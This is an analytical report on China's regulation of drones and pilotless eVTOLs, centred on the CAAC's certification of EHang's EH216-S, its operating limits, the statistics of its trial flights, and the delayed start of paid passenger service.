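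Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by UAS Vision in *Beijing Bans Drone Sales as Rest of World Buys Chinese Drones*, saw Beijing's May rules as an experiment in controlling a drone's whole life instead of only its use. This approach solves a problem that identification signals don't, because a police officer at a checkpoint doesn't need to know whether a drone is transmitting. But it is a poor model for other cities because it also prevents useful flights. Beijing had set its own growth target for the sector. Its companies can still design aircraft and write software in the city, but they must test them elsewhere unless they get a special exemption.

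### Who answers when a trial goes wrong?

The Interim Regulations put the national air traffic body in overall charge of drone flights. Article 4 makes ministries, local governments and air traffic units responsible for their own parts "according to the division of duties", but does not set out that division in detail. CCAR-92 is clearer about operating safety, making the CAAC responsible nationally and its regional offices responsible locally. In the test zones, the regional offices also supervise the work, and the city government must set up a leading group to coordinate it.

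Article 1238 of China's Civil Code requires the operator of a civil aircraft to compensate people the aircraft injures, unless the victims caused the harm deliberately. Victims don't have to prove that the company was careless or work out which office approved the flight. In Hefei, the city would bear part of the cost of an EH216-S accident because it part-owns the operator.

It is harder to decide which authority failed. The answer depends on what went wrong.

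| Accident | Who could have prevented it | Why blame would be hard to assign |
|---|---|---|
| An eVTOL's motor or battery fails | the manufacturer, the operator and the CAAC | the design, the factory and the maintenance each come under a different approval |
| A delivery drone falls on a pedestrian | the operator and the CAAC office that accepted its risk assessment | small drones have no type certificate, so the evidence came mainly from the company |
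| Two aircraft collide below 600 metres | the air traffic unit, and perhaps the city | accounts of the powers that pilot cities received don't agree |
| An illegal drone hits an aircraft on a trial route | the drone's pilot and the police | the city may have detected the drone but had no power to stop it |

The collision is the most troubling case. JiangsuNow reported that local governments taking charge of airspace below 600 metres would also take on more responsibility for managing it. If a city planned the route, a joint centre processed the application and a military unit approved the airspace, each could reasonably say the others were responsible. A city can protect itself as Shanghai has, with interim measures that require its transport department to follow the requirements of the air traffic authorities and the CAAC, leaving the main safety decisions with them.

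The CAAC's regional office is best placed to act as an independent check because it has no shares in the operator and no local growth target. But it belongs to an agency that promotes the sector. Under the test-zone guidelines, the CAAC is also expected to give the zones a "convenient channel" for approvals and to help local governments with airspace.

### Do local trials contain risk or encourage it?

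A trial limits how many people a mistake can harm. In Hefei the EH216-S takes off and lands at the same site in a park, so a fault there would affect few people and ground only a few aircraft. Trials in different places can also reveal different problems. A drone that works well in flat Hangzhou may struggle with the winds in Chongqing's valleys. Zhu Keli complains that regulation swings between chaos and paralysis, which is another reason to prefer trials, since one city can tighten its rules without stopping flights across the country.

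Jiang Chuanjin, who heads legal affairs at Heyi Aviation, makes a related argument for flying invited guests before selling tickets. He told 大皖新闻 that an airworthiness certificate shows that an aircraft meets its design requirements, but safe operation also depends on people, surroundings and management, and no country offers a precedent to copy. He has a commercial interest in sounding cautious, but his company is forgoing ticket sales while it gains experience.

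How much experience is enough is a matter of arithmetic. The company counts more than 3,000 safe flights in Hefei and Guangzhou. If the chance of an accident on each flight is *p*, the chance of 3,000 flights without one is:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when *p* is about one in 1,000. An accident-free record of that length therefore makes a higher accident rate unlikely, but it is quite compatible with a rate of one in 2,000. If Hefei opened 30 sites with ten flights a day each, that rate would mean about one accident a week. The company can learn a lot from the trial about staff, procedures and weather, but the trial is far too small to show that a city-wide network would be safe.

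There is some evidence that the central government learns from local practice. In July 2026 the Ministry of Public Security was promoting the "scan to fly" approach of Shanghai and Sichuan, which simplifies flight approvals, according to 科技日报. The CAAC may have learned from its test zones too. In 2020 it asked them to develop procedures for approving operators and to study drone safety by level of risk, and CCAR-92, which took effect in 2024, sorts flights in much the same way. But the CAAC could also have borrowed the idea from Europe, where regulators already sorted drone flights into open, specific and certified categories.

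"Scan to fly" is the clearest example of a local method spreading, and its benefit is speed. Lessons about failures are harder to trace, partly because the zones send their reports to the CAAC and need not publish them. A city trying to attract manufacturers from its neighbours would also have little reason to publicise a serious near miss.

The worry that competing cities will give too little weight to risk rests mainly on their incentives. Hefei owns part of an operator, pays for certificates and flights, and helps to run the centre that processes applications. Kong describes uneven local supervision, which would be expected if some cities cared more about growth than others. Neither point shows that a city has approved a flight it should have refused, and cities can't lower the CAAC's certification standards on their own. The greater danger is probably in the safety decisions that cities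 do control, such as where to put landing sites and how quickly to report problems.

Beijing chose to give up nearly all drone flights, which is evidence against a simple race to the bottom among cities on safety rules. But Beijing is unusual, because it has the country's leaders to protect and less to lose from a ban than Shenzhen. Both cities regulate the same machines under the same national law, so their different rules suggest that local priorities matter at least as much as any shared estimate of the risk. The CAAC would need to compare accidents and near misses per flight hour in each city, and publish the results, to show whether Shenzhen is too relaxed or Beijing too strict.

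## How did the pilotless EH216-S get its type certificate?

Cities such as Hefei can reward companies for obtaining certificates, but only the CAAC can issue them. In October 2023, it approved the design of EHang's EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft with 16 propellers and no pilot on board. The EH216-S became the first passenger eVTOL with a type certificate, according to Aviation Week's *EHang Secures First Certification For Passenger eVTOL*. Before approving the design, the CAAC had to write special conditions for it.

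The approval covers only daytime flights in dry weather, no higher than 120 metres, within sight of the crew and away from populated areas. This is narrower than the title of The Economist's *China approves the world's first flying taxi* suggests. People's safety depends in large part on these limits.

### From application to certificate

EHang applied on 28 December 2020, and the CAAC accepted the application on 19 January 2021. A CAAC certification team met the company in Guangzhou on 13 and 14 April, evaluated the design and visited EHang's research centre, according to 50SKYSHADES's *CAAC Established EH216 Type Certification Team to Further Advance Certification Process*.

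The CAAC issued its special conditions for the aircraft on 9 February 2022. The Chinese text is 32 pages long, according to AIN's *Chinese regulators adopt special conditions* (2022). That August, China gave ICAO, the UN's aviation body, an English version, *Special Conditions for EHang EH216-S Unmanned Aircraft System* (2022).

EHang and the CAAC then had to agree on the means of compliance, the methods an applicant uses to show that its aircraft meets each requirement. These can be calculations, laboratory tests, test flights or established industry standards. Some requirements are easy to test. For instance, the structure must hold 1.5 times the heaviest load expected in service, and engineers can load a frame to that level. The requirement that malicious attacks on the data links not affect flight safety is harder to test, because someone has to decide which attacks to try.

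The two sides signed a certification plan in September 2022, according to EHang's timeline, *Airworthiness Certification Process*. AAM International's *EHang Provides EH216-S eVTOL Type Certification Progress Update* (2022) reported that the review included flight performance, structural strength, the ground control station and how passengers interact with the aircraft's computers.

In December 2022 the first prototype passed a conformity inspection, in which officials check that the aircraft they are about to test matches its design documents. Otherwise, a successful test might reveal little about the design the CAAC is approving. EHang finished the last conformity flights in August 2023. These included the CAAC's own certification flights, conducted by a team led by the agency's Central South regional office, according to Aviation Week's *CAAC: EHang EH216-S eVTOL Certification In Final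 Stages*.

The CAAC approved the design on 12 October 2023, 1,018 days after the application. It issued the special conditions almost 13 months after accepting the application, and the formal verification phase took about ten months.

Macey (2023), in *EHang Obtains Type Certificate for EH216-S*, reports that EHang made over 40,000 flights to adjust the aircraft and completed more than 500 test items. The formal conformity tests had over 450 items in 65 categories. These counts come from EHang. The tests covered crash protection, fire resistance, toxic gases, software, electromagnetic interference and the data links, and engineers deliberately introduced defects and faults to see how the aircraft responded.

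The 40,000 flights are probably the weakest evidence, although the number is the most impressive. A company makes adjustment flights while it is still tuning the aircraft, so many of them tested something other than the final design. The 450 formal items are stronger evidence because they had to follow methods that the CAAC had accepted. The figures don't include how many tests the aircraft failed at first, or what EHang changed as a result.

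The first aircraft received its airworthiness certificate in December 2023 and went to a company under the Guangzhou Development District, according to TechNode's *EHang delivers its first unpiloted passenger carrying e aircraft* (2023). EHang did not get its production certificate until March 2024, so it built that aircraft under the type certificate alone. The data sheet permits this, but inspectors normally have to check each aircraft built this way more closely.

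### What the special conditions require

The special conditions apply to fully electric aircraft with at most two seats, a take-off weight under 650 kilograms and no wings or rudders to steer with. These aircraft control their flight by changing the speed of their propellers. An aircraft like the EH216-S cannot glide like an aeroplane or descend on a freely turning rotor like a helicopter that has lost its engine, so its motors must keep turning until it lands.

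The central clause is therefore PEU.F010, on failures. It applies to all the systems in the aircraft that safe operation depends on, separately and together. It sorts failures by their worst result:

| Result of the failure | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | "extremely improbable", and never the result of a single failure |
| Hazardous | "extremely remote" |
| Major | "remote" |

For catastrophic failures, an applicant has to pass both tests. Even if EHang could show that a certain computer would break down only once in ten billion hours, the design would fail if that breakdown alone would bring the aircraft down. The rule protects against mistaken estimates, because engineers can misjudge how often a part breaks far more easily than whether it has a spare.

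This requirement is easiest to meet for the motors. If one of the 16 stops, the other 15 have to supply about 7% more lift on average. Each motor can run at 5.8 kilowatts continuously and at 18 kilowatts for two minutes, which leaves ample spare power for a short flight to a landing place. The requirement is harder to meet for systems that all the motors share, such as the flight control software and the electricity supply.

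PEU.E025 requires the aircraft to have more than one energy system, and a failure in one, including a fire, must not disable another. The batteries must be separate from the cabin, and the crew must be able to isolate a failed battery. The batteries must also hold enough energy to keep the motors running safely after likely component failures.

PEU.F060 requires the flight control system to work without relying on the data links. If the aircraft needed commands from the ground to stay level, every gap in mobile phone coverage would be an emergency. The onboard computers must be able to complete the planned route on their own and keep the aircraft within its safe speeds and angles.

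The crew still needs a link to intervene, and the aircraft connects to its ground station over 4G mobile networks. If it uses commercial networks, the special conditions require backup from a different provider. PEU.F065 requires EHang to include procedures in the flight manual for the loss of all links in each operational situation. A companion clause requires the aircraft to try to reconnect automatically, fly independently in the meantime, and respond to events according to its own condition. The manual determines whether it then continues, turns back or lands.

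PEU.F075 requires the system to detect and avoid terrain, obstacles, weather beyond its limits and, in the English text, "other UAs" (unmanned aircraft) closer than a safe distance. The list doesn't mention crewed aircraft, although drones and helicopters have already had near misses in Shenzhen. The wording may be partly due to translation, and the clause opens with a general duty to avoid conflicts and other dangers, which could include helicopters.

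The certified design includes the ground station and its links to the aircraft. The station must display warnings, with sound for the serious ones, and have procedures for handling its own failure without endangering the aircraft. The ground crew must be able to see inside the cabin and talk to the passengers, and a call from either side must connect automatically. Passengers also have a few duties. In a cabin fire, they would have to use the extinguisher because no crew is on board.

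One clause on data recording looks weak. The special conditions set requirements for a crash-resistant recorder, but also allow an aircraft without one if it transmits its important data to the ground. If an accident began with a lost link, investigators could then have no data from the last seconds of the flight, unless the aircraft had also stored it on board.

### How improbable is "extremely improbable"?

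The special conditions give no number for "extremely improbable". In aviation the phrase usually means no more than one failure in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where such figures come from. Regulators wanted fewer than one accident per ten million hours from all of an aircraft's systems combined, and they assumed that a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could kill people. Dividing the target equally among them gives:

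10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

It isn't certain that the CAAC used this figure for the EH216-S. The special conditions leave the means of compliance to a separate agreement between the agency and the applicant, and there seems to be no public version of that agreement that includes a number. *Research on airworthiness technology and standards for low-altitude equipment* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes CAAC guidance for drones that sets the acceptable level of safety according to the risk of the operation. Under that approach, an aircraft that flies only over empty land could have an easier target than one that flies over a city.

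The probability that counts as "extremely improbable" makes a large practical difference. If 1,000 aircraft each flew 1,000 hours a year and had 100 possible catastrophic failures, each with a probability of one in a billion per flight hour, the fleet would have such an accident about once in ten years. At one in ten million, it would have about ten a year. The published text does not settle which probability is required, so an applicant could call either one extremely improbable.

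Test flying cannot show that an aircraft meets the stricter target of one accident in a billion hours. If EHang's 40,000 adjustment flights lasted ten minutes each, they totaled about 6,700 hours. Even if they all used the final design and had no accidents, they would show only that the accident rate is unlikely to be worse than about one in 2,200 hours, which is about 450,000 times the target rate.

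Engineers therefore reach these figures by analysis. They estimate how often each part fails and work out which combinations would be catastrophic. If each of two independent power supplies fails once in 30,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. The weakness of the method is the word "independent". Let *r* be the failure rate of each supply and *β* the share of failures that disable both at once. The chance of losing both in a given hour is then roughly:

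*r*² + *βr*

If only one failure in 1,000 spreads to the other supply, perhaps through a fire or a fault in shared software, the second term is about one in 30 million. The pair is then 30 times less safe than in the first calculation. The quality of the whole safety case can depend on a number as small and hard to measure as *β*, so the clause on battery independence is among the most important in the document.

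The method also has trouble with accidents in which nothing breaks. Ding and colleagues argue that traditional analysis looks for failed parts and can miss dangers that arise when parts that work as intended interact. For example, an aircraft might detour around a drone, as it should, then meet a headwind and arrive at its landing site with too little charge. PEU.F010 covers such a case only if someone thought of it during the analysis.

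### What the data sheet allows

CAAC's *Type Certificate Data Sheet* (2023), the certificate's five-page public annex, contains the limits that an operator must obey.

| Subject | Limit |
|---|---|
| Height | 120 m above the ground, and 1,000 m above sea level |
| Speed | 90 km/h in level flight; never above 105 km/h |
| Load | two seats; 620 kg at take-off |
| Time and temperature | daylight only; 5°C to 40°C |
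| Weather | no flight in known or forecast rain, snow, thunderstorms, icing, sandstorms or heavy fog |
| Airspace | segregated from other traffic |
| Ground below | sparsely populated areas |
| Remote crew | at least two operators, with the aircraft in the crew's sight |
| Battery | at least 25% charge left on landing |
| Water | no operation on water, including take-off, landing and ditching |

The six cities chosen for eVTOL trials are supposed to manage airspace up to 600 metres, but the EH216-S's height limit confines it to the lowest fifth of that. It shares this layer with hobby drones, for which the authorities opened a lot of airspace in May 2026, so somebody must keep the drones out of its routes. The aircraft is also limited to 1,000 metres above sea level, so it can't legally fly in cities such as Kunming, which is at about 1,900 metres.

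If the data sheet gives the capacity of the whole set of batteries, they hold about 20 kilowatt-hours, and the 25% reserve would run all the motors at their maximum continuous power for only a little over three minutes. At 90 kilometres an hour, the aircraft could fly about five kilometres in that time, or less against the wind. A short sightseeing loop never gets that far from its landing site, but a route across a city would need emergency landing places along the way.

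EHang interprets two of the limits more loosely than a reader unfamiliar with aviation might. One requires the crew to be able to see the aircraft. The data sheet includes observers in the remote crew where the operation needs them, and in October 2023 the company said it would post extra observers wherever the operators could not see the aircraft themselves, according to 50SKYSHADES's *EHang Continues to Promote Operations and Commercial Deployment of EH216-S*. A chain of observers would allow longer routes but require more staff.

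The other is the ban on water operations. EHang takes it to mean that the aircraft may not use water as a runway, and says sightseeing flights may still cross lakes, rivers and the seaside. The Chinese wording allows this reading, since it bans operating on water and does not mention flying above it. But it also bans ditching, and an aircraft that loses power over the middle of a lake has nowhere else to land. The special conditions set flotation requirements only for applicants seeking approval to land on water, so a careful operator would keep its routes within easy reach of the shore.

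EHang said it had agreed these limits with the CAAC for an initial phase under a "progressive risk" principle, and would lift them in stages until the aircraft could fly across cities. There is little sign that this has happened. The data sheet's change record has a single entry, the first issue of 12 October 2023, and no later revision seems to be public. In its annual report of May 2026, EHang still listed daytime flying and segregated, uncontrolled airspace over sparsely populated areas as current limits, according to Webull's *EHang publishes 2025 annual report on Form 20-F* (2026). The available summary of the report does not list the rules on weather, water and visual contact, so their status is less certain, but the CAAC has not announced any change to them.

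The limits may be part of the reason for the delay, because they also restrict the evidence EHang can collect. Dry daytime flights over a park can't show how the aircraft behaves in rain, at night or among tall buildings, so EHang will need new tests for each limit it wants the CAAC to lift.

### How the limits make up for what the design leaves open

An airliner's type certificate depends mostly on the aircraft itself. The CAAC could accept more uncertainty about the EH216-S because it controlled where and when the aircraft would fly.

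| Danger | What the design must do | What the limits add |
|---|---|---|
| Collision in the air | detect and avoid other unmanned aircraft | segregated airspace; the crew or an observer can see what is nearby |
| Crash onto people | survive any single failure | few people underneath |
| Bad weather | detect or avoid conditions beyond its limits | no take-off when rain, snow or fog is forecast |
| Loss of power | separate energy systems | a quarter of the charge still left on landing |
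| Lost data link | finish the flight without commands | short routes near the crew |

The limit on population has the largest effect. If a falling aircraft sweeps an area of 100 square metres, it would hit one person on average in a district with 10,000 people per square kilometre, all of them outdoors. Over land with 50 people per square kilometre, it would hit someone in one crash out of 200. In this example, the rule makes a crash 200 times less dangerous to bystanders without making a crash less likely.

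However, it does not protect the two people in the cabin, who suffer the full consequences of a crash wherever it happens. Segregated airspace, daylight and dry weather protect them as well as bystanders, but only the aircraft's design protects them from a battery fire or a software fault. The CAAC could therefore rely on its limits much more to protect people on the ground than to protect passengers.

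Visual contact is also of limited use if the link fails. A crew that sees a kite or a crane near the route can use the link to tell the aircraft to stop or turn back, but without it the crew can only watch and call the emergency services.

### What the aircraft decides for itself

According to DRONE.jp, EHang describes the EH216-S as an autonomous aerial vehicle and lists its basic design principles as full redundancy, autonomous flight and "cluster management", or control of several aircraft together. Its autonomy is fairly modest. The special conditions require it to fly "autonomously according to the flight plan", and people on the ground choose the plan. The ground station must make it hard to choose the wrong route.

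Within the plan, the computers do all the flying. They set the speed of each motor many times a second and reject commands that would take the aircraft outside its safe range. The rules also provide for a remote operator to fly it directly, but the system must keep the operator's commands within the same range so the crew can't stall or overload the aircraft by mistake. Most of this resembles the autopilot and flight protection systems in a modern airliner, except that no pilot is on board to take over when those systems disengage.

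The aircraft may act without waiting for a person in two situations. If it detects an obstacle, it can leave its planned route, and the ground station must inform the crew. If it loses its links to the ground, it must control the flight itself. Engineers have presumably decided these responses in advance, but the aircraft's software has to identify which situation it is in. If it misidentified a flock of birds as a building, or the reverse, no one on the ground could correct the error in time.

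The special conditions do not mention machine learning or artificial intelligence, and the data sheet does not state whether any part of the aircraft uses them. In 2022, according to AAM International, EHang reported good results with algorithms based on aerodynamics. This suggests that the aircraft uses conventional control software, at least to keep itself steady. A manufacturer would be most tempted to use a trained model for obstacle detection.

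If EHang did use a trained network, PEU.F010 would still apply, because it covers every system whatever its technology, but it would be very hard to satisfy. An engineer can list the ways a motor controller breaks and estimate how often each occurs. A trained network can fail to recognise a power cable without any part breaking, and its error rate on test images is a good guide only to flights that resemble those images. To show that it misses a fatal obstacle less than once in a billion hours, a company would need a second, independent method of detection or an extraordinary amount of data. Ding and colleagues describe a fundamental conflict between machine learning, whose workings engineers often can't explain, and aviation's assumption that they can explain a design. They propose a separate set of AI requirements for low-altitude aircraft, alongside those for structures and control systems.

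The special conditions contain no test for trained models. This gap does little harm for now if the aircraft follows fixed routes in segregated airspace. It would matter much more if EHang replaced conventional software with a trained model in an update, because the CAAC would have to assess the change under those conditions.

The special conditions allow one ground station to control several aircraft, provided that the station clearly shows which one the crew is commanding and warns of conflicting flight plans before take-off. The data sheet still requires at least two operators. If they control only one aircraft, the EH216-S needs one operator per seat, so keeping the pilot on the ground saves no labour.

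### Was this a sound way to certify it?

Supporters of special conditions can point to how slowly ordinary rules change after accidents. Ding and colleagues cite the airliner that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds stopped its engines. American regulators did not add a related engine test to their rules until June 2023, more than 14 years later. If the CAAC had waited for experience to produce a complete standard for pilotless passenger aircraft, that experience would have included accidents. Writing the requirements as safety goals also let the CAAC avoid prescribing a particular design for a technology that will change.

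A related argument is that requirements should be proportionate to risk, because rules that are too weak lead to accidents and rules that are too strict can keep a safer technology out of service. A regulator should hesitate to delay an electric aircraft that might save lives by replacing dangerous helicopter flights. This concern about strict rules applies less here, because a sightseeing flight over a park mostly replaces staying on the ground.

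The strongest criticism comes from Ding, who works at the Civil Aviation University of China, which the CAAC oversees. The paper he led concludes that certifying new aircraft case by case has been inefficient and not rigorous enough in its technical logic. Each new design requires another negotiation, and two teams may resolve the same problem differently. The CAAC told ICAO that it would use its experience with the EH216-S to develop broader standards. By late 2025 it had issued a second set of special conditions, for the V2000CG, a pilotless cargo eVTOL of more than a tonne, but China still had no general standard for pilotless passenger aircraft.

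The choice of framework is also open to question. The CAAC starts from its drone rules, which grade the risk of the operation, when it certifies pilotless eVTOLs, but draws on the established standards for aeroplanes and helicopters when there is a pilot. Drone regulation focuses on people on the ground and crewed aircraft nearby, and does not cover passengers. The CAAC filled much of that gap by adding clauses on crash protection, breathable air, evacuation and fire, many of which resemble those for conventional aircraft. Still, passengers in similar aircraft might receive different levels of protection depending on whether there is a pilot.

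The public can read the goals but not the means of compliance, so it can't tell how demanding the CAAC was about the two or three numbers on which the safety case depends. EHang has a legitimate interest in keeping its designs from competitors, but an agency can publish its methods without revealing a company's designs, as Europe's aviation regulator has done for small eVTOLs since 2021.

Another worry is that the CAAC worked so closely with the applicant. In its paper for ICAO, China says the purpose of the new certification strategy is to promote passenger drones. According to Macey, whose account follows EHang's, the CAAC and the company worked out the certification basis and means of compliance together around the aircraft's particular features. The regional office that led the final test flights then guided the company towards its production certificate. Some of this is unavoidable,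 because the applicant knows the aircraft best and regulators everywhere negotiate special conditions with applicants. The CAAC also brought in experts from aviation institutions and research organisations, but the process had no reviewer without an interest in the result who could publish an opinion.

The limits are the best evidence that the CAAC did not simply give EHang what it wanted. The company's business plan depends on flying across cities, which the certified aircraft is not allowed to do. Although EHang holds all four approvals, it was still waiting in August 2026 for permission to sell tickets to the public, according to 每日经济新闻. Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* calls its position an "indefinite regulatory stall".

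## Has the EH216-S carried the paying public?

Evidence to early December 2026 suggests that the EH216-S has not carried paying members of the public in China. EHang's two certified operators have flown the aircraft in trials since spring 2025, but according to the latest reports, neither had begun selling tickets to the public.

### The two operator certificates

The CAAC issued both certificates on 28 March 2025, Zhao (2025) reported for CGTN in *China issues first Operation Certificate for passenger eVTOLs*. One went to Guangdong EHang General Aviation, a wholly owned subsidiary of EHang, and the other to Heyi Aviation (called Hey Airlines in some English-language reports), EHang's joint venture with Hefei's state investors.

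EHang therefore owns one operator and part of the other, and it built the aircraft that both fly. This helps faults found in service reach the designers quickly, and EHang must report confirmed defects to the CAAC within 48 hours. The drawback is that no independent airline is in a position to complain about the aircraft.

Because the flights carry people, both companies had to meet all the requirements of CCAR-92. The certificate confirms that the drone meets the standards for safe operation, according to 广州日报's *China issues 1st batch of passenger drone operation certificates* (2025). The certificate allows very little flying. Moran (2026), in *The flying taxi has been "five years away"*, describes flights that carry one passenger, although the aircraft has two seats, and that hover and circle inside a designated zone before landing on the pad they took off from.

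Operator certificates under CCAR-92 last 24 months, so both companies should need to renew theirs in March 2027. They may reach that date without selling a ticket.

### Are tickets on sale?

Zhao wrote in March 2025 that passengers could start buying tickets for sightseeing and urban commuting in Guangzhou and Hefei, and an EHang press release (2025) made much the same claim. The CAAC also announced that China had entered the "commercial operation stage" of autonomous passenger drones, according to Xinhua's *China issues 1st batch of passenger drone operation certificates* (2025). These statements are best read as describing what the certificates allowed. Even then, commuting was not possible, because the data sheet confines the aircraft to sparsely populated areas.

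On 12 March 2026, EHang (2026) announced that it expected ticketed sightseeing to begin that month, "marking the transition from internal trial run to commercial operations". By the company's account, the previous year's flights had been trials.

In an article dated 30 July 2026, Moran writes that tickets are already on sale, with an early-bird fare of 299 yuan (about US$41). The article relies on what EHang told investors in March, so Moran seems to have mistaken the company's plan to sell tickets for actual sales.

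In mid-July, however, a reporter from 每日经济新闻 visited the Hefei site in Luogang Park and learned that it was still on trial, without approval to sell tickets to the public. On 3 August Jiang Chuanjin, Heyi Aviation's head of legal affairs, told 大皖新闻 that the flights were mainly for invited customers and media. The booking system may have added to the confusion, since it could easily be mistaken for ticket sales. 每日经济新闻 reports that people can reserve a flight through a phone program, while 大皖新闻 describes public booking as a future service.

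Reports from Guangzhou are less direct, but EHang (2026) covers both sites in the results it published on 25 August. The company reports 17 months of "routine trial operations" and says it is uncertain when Chinese regulators will approve commercial passenger service. The standard company description at the end of the same release describes the EH216-S as "now commercially operated". The account of trials is more believable, because EHang also withdrew its revenue forecast for the year over the missing approvals.

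On 8 September an EHang executive in Hefei still described commercial operation as something for the future, according to 闫 (2026) in *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*. EHang has announced several foreign projects since then, most recently a test in Spain on 3 December (证券时报, *亿航EH216-S在西班牙利里亚完成应急响应飞行验证*), but there is no sign that ticket sales have begun in China. The reports don't mention prices, so some of the invited customers in Hefei may have paid, but an ordinary visitor could not buy a seat.

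### Why the operators are waiting

Heyi Aviation has had to work out its staff training, insurance, maintenance standards and emergency plans without a precedent to copy, according to Jiang. It uses the invited flights to collect feedback and improve its procedures.

In March 2026, about a year after the CAAC certified the two operators, it was still working with EHang on the first training standard for the ground crew who supervise the pilotless flights. Until that standard exists, the CAAC gives crew members special authorisation, and it had recently enlarged the pool of authorised crew. According to Moran, EHang gave the work on training as one reason for the year's gap between the certificates and the planned start of sales.

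Since August, EHang has given another reason. Its chief executive, Hu Huazhi, told investors that a major accident involving a piloted light-sport aircraft at the end of June had made regulators more cautious and delayed the approval in Hefei. He said the accident had no direct connection with EHang's aircraft. 财新网's *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (2026) also reports that regulators have been more careful with the whole sector since then, which has slowed approvals, the acceptance of delivered aircraft and commercial launches.

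The accident can't explain the whole delay, because EHang had planned to start selling tickets in March and three months passed without any sales before the accident. Something else was holding up approval in the spring, perhaps crew training or a regulator who was not yet satisfied.

EHang already holds all four approvals, so it isn't clear what is still missing before tickets can be sold. 每日经济新闻 reports that ticket sales need final regulatory approval, and EHang's chief financial officer says the policies and supporting arrangements for commercial passenger flights are unfinished.

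A company can reasonably object to this. If the CAAC found the aircraft and the operators safe in March 2025, it learned nothing new about the EH216-S from the crash of a different aircraft with a pilot on board, and companies cannot easily plan around an unwritten extra condition. But an accident can expose weaknesses in supervision or airspace control that affect every aircraft. Ticket sales would also bring many more flights, and passengers who know less about the risk than invited guests do. The delay is some evidence that officials are not rushing the flagship aircraft of a favoured industry into service, though it may owe as much to fear of blame as to a judgement about safety.

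### From loops to routes

The flights in Luogang Park follow a fixed sightseeing loop. Heyi Aviation plans to add fixed routes between two places once it has suitable airspace and the necessary operating permits.

A route between two sites requires the air traffic authorities to approve a corridor and the CAAC to expand the operator's permissions. The second site needs its own crew and charging equipment, and a delay there can leave an arriving aircraft with nowhere to land. For a commute across a city, the CAAC would also have to lift the data sheet's restriction to sparsely populated areas.

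EHang has begun small-scale internal trials on its first point-to-point test route, at its Guangzhou headquarters. It is using them to check route planning, ground support, emergency responses and the dispatching of several aircraft.

The EH216-S has also flown longer demonstration routes. In December 2025 an EH216-series aircraft crossed the 22 kilometres of sea between Hainan and Guangdong in 18 minutes, using a new solid-state battery. In June 2026 an EH216-S crossed Erhai Lake in Yunnan in under ten minutes. The lake is almost 2,000 metres above sea level and the data sheet's limit is 1,000 metres, so that flight presumably needed separate permission. These flights show that the aircraft can cover the distance in good conditions, but they are weak evidence that it could run a daily service with ageing batteries, changing weather and late passengers.

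The expected time savings are also somewhat overstated. 大皖新闻 and Moran both give a maximum speed of 130 kilometres an hour, but the data sheet limits level flight to 90. Excluding boarding, a ten-kilometre trip would take nearly seven minutes at the legal speed, compared with under five at the advertised one.

### What accident-free flights can prove (author's own arithmetic)

With 3,000 accident-free flights, an accident rate above about one in 1,000 is unlikely. The same reasoning works for any number of flights. If *p* is the chance of an accident on each flight, the chance of *n* flights without one is close to e^(−*np*), and setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on *p*:

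e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

EHang counts more than 5,000 flights in Hefei, according to 闫. If none of them had an accident, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is 6 in 10,000 flights. At any higher rate, the chance of 5,000 flights without an accident would be less than 1 in 20. The true rate may be far lower, but these flights alone can't show that.

| Accident-free flights | 95% upper bound on the accident rate |
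|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 flights |
| 5,000 | 1 in 1,700 flights |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 flights |
| 180 million | 1 in 60 million flights |

If each flight lasts ten minutes, the last row matches the traditional target of one accident per ten million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems combined. A thousand aircraft, each making 15 flights a day, would need about 33 years to demonstrate that rate, so trial flights can only supplement engineers' analysis of failures.

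The calculation also makes the trials look more informative than they are, because it assumes that future flights will resemble past ones. The Hefei flights followed the same loop with a crew close by, so a thousand more of them would reveal very little about crossing a river with a battery at the end of its life. If EHang changes the flight software or the battery, some of the old record will no longer apply, and engineers will have to judge how much.

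Trials are far better at testing parts and procedures. Each flight uses 16 motors, so 5,000 flights give 80,000 motor runs. If no motor failed, the same formula puts the failure rate below about 4 in 100,000 runs, and engineers can combine that figure with the aircraft's ability to fly on 15 motors. The operator can also learn how often passengers panic, wind prevents flights and the crew has to intervene. Publishing those numbers would raise public confidence more than a larger total of safe flights would.

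The reported flight totals are hard to reconcile. In early August 大皖新闻 reported more than 3,000 flights for Hefei and Guangzhou together. Five weeks later 闫 reported more than 5,000 for Hefei alone. Even if all the earlier flights had been in Hefei, the site would have needed over 50 flights a day in those five weeks, while 5,000 flights in 17 months is an average of about ten a day. The two figures more likely count different things, and one may include flights from before the certificates.

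### Has the aircraft had an accident?

EHang reports nearly 100,000 safe flights by the EH216 series in 23 countries, up from the 60,000 that Zhao reported in March 2025. Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026) gave the same total in October but did not call the flights safe. The Chinese press coverage of the Hefei trials mentions no accident, and Hu told investors that neither technology nor safety caused the delay.

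This is reassuring but weak evidence. The count comes from EHang, which doesn't define a safe flight, so it might include an emergency landing that hurt nobody. There seems to be no public log of faults and incidents to compare it with. The total also mixes passenger flights with test flights and covers a whole family of aircraft, including firefighting and cargo versions, so it isn't the record of one certified design. EHang reports an average satisfaction score of 4.94 out of 5 from passengers at the two Chinese sites, but these were invited guests, who can't judge the safety of the batteries from a pleasant flight.

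### Sales and losses

EHang earns most of its money by selling aircraft, so its revenue doesn't depend directly on ticket sales. But its results suggest that buyers have been waiting for regulators.

| | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| eVTOLs delivered | 216 | 221 | 40 |
| Revenue (million yuan) | 456.2 | 509.5 | 103.6 |
| Net loss (million yuan) | 230.0 | 231.0 | 254.7 |

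EHang lost more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, even though it had delivered 100 aircraft and made its first quarterly profit in the last quarter of 2025. Its half-year revenue was 17.3% of the 600 million yuan it had forecast for 2026, according to 财新网, and the company dropped the forecast without replacing it. By late August, its shares had fallen about 95% from their 2021 peak.

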